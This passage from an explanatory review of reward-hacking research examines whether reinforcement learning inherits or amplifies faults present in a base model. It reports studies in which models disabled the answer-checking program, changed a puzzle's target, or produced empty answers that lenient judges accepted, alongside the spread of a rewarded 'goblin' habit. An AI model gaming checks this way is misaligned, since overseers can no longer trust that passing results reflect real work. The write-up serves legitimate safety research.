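Nief and colleagues found that the transfer depends heavily on how the student is trained. They mainly used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LoRA, in which the rank of the added weights limits how complex the change can be. When the teacher favoured wolves, the share of student responses that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to about 21% at rank 8 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of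 a conversation) differed between training and testing. For example, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in 12.9% of responses when tested without a system prompt.

These results suggest that the transfer is fragile in open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the transfer in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation applies there, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

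Commercial training can also spread traits between prompts. In 2026, OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins and similar creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally given higher scores to creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

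The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded style, especially when developers reuse the outputs as fine-tuning data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* adds that goblin mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality. Using outputs from one prompt as training examples for another breaks the same premise that removing the instruction broke in the hacking experiment.

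### Wrong programs that pass the tests

RL on a model's own samples avoids the problem of borrowed data. If it preserved the proportions of p*, a trained model's accepted mistakes would match those of its base model. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this with programming problems whose original tests, about three per problem, accepted some wrong programs. About 105 additional tests per problem identified false positives, programs that pass the original tests but fail the additional ones.

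Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems with GRPO and no KL penalty, rewarding programs that passed the original tests. False positives made up 15.3% of passing programs before training, 14.5% in the first quarter of the run and 15.2% in the last. Zhang also reports a share of 8.8% for all rewarded programs pooled, so the steady share during training is better evidence than its close match with the base model.

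Problems with a larger share of false positives in the base model also tended to have a larger share during training (rank correlation 0.80). For nine of the 11 persistent kinds of error that Zhang examined, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the base model's false positives as among the trained model's.

Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong programs. The rest included correct programs that the additional tests rejected by mistake.

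This result is consistent with inheritance, but also with the model barely changing, since such a model would keep its proportions too. Accuracy on held-out problems from the same collection rose by less than three points, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when RL changes a model substantially. Zhang cites a study by Zhou (2026) in which best-of-n reproduced the inflated scores that a model gained by training against a language-model judge. Selection alone can therefore produce some faults that people might attribute to learning.

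### When RL amplifies a rare fault

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different outcome. In its experiment, the model receives one file with a number puzzle and another with the program that checks the answer, and it can rewrite both. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the check. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept had passed by cheating. The researchers fine-tuned several smaller models on this data and then trained them with GRPO.

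After fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated. Within 100 steps of RL, several had learned to exploit the checker, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated in 96% of its outputs. Conditioning on success is unlikely to explain this rise. If a model cheats 1.2% of the time and cheating always passes, cheating makes up 96% of p* only if honest attempts succeed about 0.05% of the time. Some of the models abandoned correct solutions as they cheated more, so their honest success rate had probably been much higher than that.

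The cheating in the fine-tuning data came from another model, but that alone can't explain the amplification. Khalifa and colleagues also trained eight models with RL directly, and two of them learned to cheat. One, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, cheated about 60% of the time by changing the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model almost always disabled the checker instead. It may have learned that method from the fine-tuning data, although the two models also differ in size.

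A comparison of released models is weak evidence of a similar rise. On tool-use tasks with loopholes, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found an exploit rate of 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by RL. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares this with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model. Conditioning on success would produce such an increase only if outputs with exploits succeeded about 27 times as often as outputs without them. But the released V3 had its own post-training and was not R1-Zero's starting point, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

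### Predicting which fault comes first

The base model can still help to predict which fault RL will amplify. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO against language-model judges that sometimes accept answers with no mathematical content. The model produced such answers too rarely on its own for training to exploit them, so for the main runs they first replaced about a quarter of its fine-tuning examples with 14 types of empty answer. For each type, they multiplied the model's rate of producing it by the judge's rate of accepting it. This product is the numerator in Bayes' rule, so it ranks the types by their expected share of p*.

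In all 12 main runs where exploitation took hold, the type with the highest product was the first to spread. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that type in only six of these runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where honest answers rarely earned a reward.

Later in training, the proportions moved away from p*. In several runs, a type that the judge accepted more often overtook the one that had been more common. Repeated conditioning would have this effect if the network can't predict which problems each type will pass on. In one setting that Lyu and colleagues tested, the judge accepted one type 61% of the time and another 90%. If the first type starts out four times as common as the second, the second overtakes it after four rounds of exact conditioning.

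Predicting when a fault will take over is harder. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 RL runs on programming problems with loopholes and noted when at least half of a model's samples exploited them. Models that exploited a loophole more often before training did not always reach that point sooner. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the number of samples per prompt, the learning rate and chance. A simulator they fitted to ten runs of a small model predicted the median time for a larger one with an average error of 11.3%, but it needed the training recipe as well as the starting model's behaviour. The definition of p* uses only the base policy and the verifier, so it can't predict the timing.
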